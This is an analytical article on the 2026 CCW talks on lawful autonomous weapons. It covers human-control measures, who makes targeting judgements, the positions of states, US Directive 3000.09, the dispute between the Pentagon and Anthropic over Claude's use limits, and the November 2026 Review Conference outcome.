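The first measure is a responsible chain of command, so that somebody has authority over the weapon and must answer for its use. Commanders must also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. The machine may not make significant changes to its own mission without a human, which rules out learning new kinds of target during a flight. Somebody must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must have a way to destroy or disable itself.

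The limit on the number of attacks can greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful attack before a person checks the results. Suppose a launcher carries 20 munitions and each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of hitting something it should not. If it fires them all, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If it must stop after three and wait for a person to look at the results, the chance before that check is about 14 per cent. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of the adopted measures mentions scale, types of target, duration and area, but not the number of attacks, which may remain only as part of "scale".

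None of these measures requires anyone to watch the weapon. A drone with no radio could meet the December draft's requirements if its commander limited it to a small search area and a narrow class of targets, and if a timer disabled it after 40 minutes. Only deactivation by an operator requires a working link, and the draft allowed self-destruction instead. States have mostly settled for control exercised before launch, which is close to what Schraagen calls bounded autonomy.

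Türkiye put this reading on the record, saying that nobody should take the report to require "constant direct human control" of a weapon from start to finish. It added that machines may still act alone within a mission a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect themselves. No other delegation asked to speak on the point when the chair invited comments. Türkiye's view fits the measures, though the other delegations' silence does not make it a shared interpretation.

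A week later Austria told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems." This statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The two statements are compatible if control includes setting limits that still hold when nobody is watching, but they conflict if control means being able to intervene. Austria had joined the consensus on a text that does not require a person to be able to intervene at every moment, though it complained that the text was well below its expectations.

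### Who makes the legal judgement

The December draft also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which is hard to apply when a machine chooses the target. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is one.

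Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal matches its library. People can decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and store their signals, but the munition has to confirm the particular radar, because people do not know before launch which one it will find. If the law reserved every part of the assessment for people, he argues, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, and the GGE's rules for using such weapons would make no sense. He therefore reads the phrase to mean that a human must answer for the assessment but need not perform all of it.

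The ICRC treats each attack by such a weapon as starting when someone activates it. At that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. Sari objects that there is not yet a particular target to verify at activation. But the ICRC's test is workable where nearly everything that could match the target profile is a lawful target, as with warships in a stretch of sea closed to other traffic. The limits on area and time also have a clear purpose under this test, because nobody could make the judgement without them.

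Sari's reading would allow more attacks, and it depends more on the quality of the machine. By his account, an army may delegate part of the verification only if the operator can anticipate how the system will do it and explain afterwards how it did. He found that condition in the June 2026 draft, under which weapons were to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates removed those words in September, so the final text supports his view of delegation less well than the draft did.

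### What the main parties want

The ICRC accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed one of these, a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

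The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it, which is not a risk with a tank. The rule would permit a munition that seeks out military radars but not one that seeks out vans, and nobody would have to judge who is inside the target. It would also rule out many targets that armies lawfully attack today, which helps explain why it had disappeared from the drafts by July.

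The number of states that want a treaty has grown. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that 42 were ready to negotiate in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's members, or 55 per cent. In November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but its figure includes states that are only open to a binding instrument.

Austria argues that without common rules, countries will develop their own interpretations and weaken the law. It told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve anything the experts had left unsettled. Its strongest evidence is the September report, which took three years to produce and lost several of its firmest provisions in the final two days.

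Russia says that international law already fully covers these weapons and it has seen no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. If they do, an outside body could hardly ever find that a state had too little control. The position is also hard to separate from Russia's interests, since Russia has probably used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine.

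In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document because states could apply one immediately and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision has some force, since the GGE's agreement on three verbs never lasted more than a few months. But states could also easily weaken a non-binding document, or ignore it without breaking the law.

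China took a middle position. It supports developing rules within the convention, and asked for a mandate that everybody could accept.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy already allows for much of what the GGE agreed. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit LAWS, contrary to some news reports. The United States told the GGE in 2018 that Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" because no single level suits every weapon. It said the standard requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

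The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operators, or else to stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Guns like Phalanx, which defend crewed ships and bases under an operator's supervision, are exempt.

The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report. The word "appropriate" is so vague that almost any revision could keep it. Changes to the senior review and the limits on time and area would better show whether a new version loosens control, because these provisions require officials and engineers to do something specific.

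In early 2026 the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic disputed who may set such limits. The department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement of 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them.

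The department replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it refused to let a supplier decide which lawful uses were acceptable. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving its work to other companies' models. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The two sides said similar things about the weapons but disagreed about authority. The department could argue that an elected government answers for the use of force, and that commanders should not learn during a war that a company can veto how they use its product. Anthropic could argue that it knew its model's weaknesses better than the customer did, and that requiring use to be "lawful" was a weak safeguard when American policy permits autonomous weapons. A company may also decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But contractual limits hold only while the customer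 has no other supplier, and the department soon found several.

The restriction was also narrower than the public argument suggested. It applied to weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. Anthropic's condition on weapons did not forbid Claude's reported work alongside Maven in the Iran campaign, because officers approved the strikes. The company's rule and the GGE's description draw the same line, with software that proposes targets on the permitted side.

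### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the September report. They endorsed its elements but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The seven states in the table are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

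| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument, legal form left open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

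The GGE, previously tasked only with assembling elements of an instrument, now has two years to write the instrument itself. It will then recommend whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

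Thöni's description is fair on procedure, because delegates will be drafting an instrument for the first time. The substance has hardly changed. In a paper for the conference, the ICRC observed that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly restated general principles of the law. The talks will continue for two more years under the same consensus rule, so the states that removed provisions in September can remove them again. The members could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

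Outside the CCW, treaty supporters have a majority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A majority could try to write a treaty in another forum, but Russia has said that would be counterproductive.

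Such a treaty, like a CCW protocol, would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries now fighting with AI-guided weapons, or selling them, might stay out. A treaty could still be worthwhile. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. Autonomous weapons are harder to regulate because armies already rely on some of them, and because an inspector can recognise a laser more easily than a software setting. The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.
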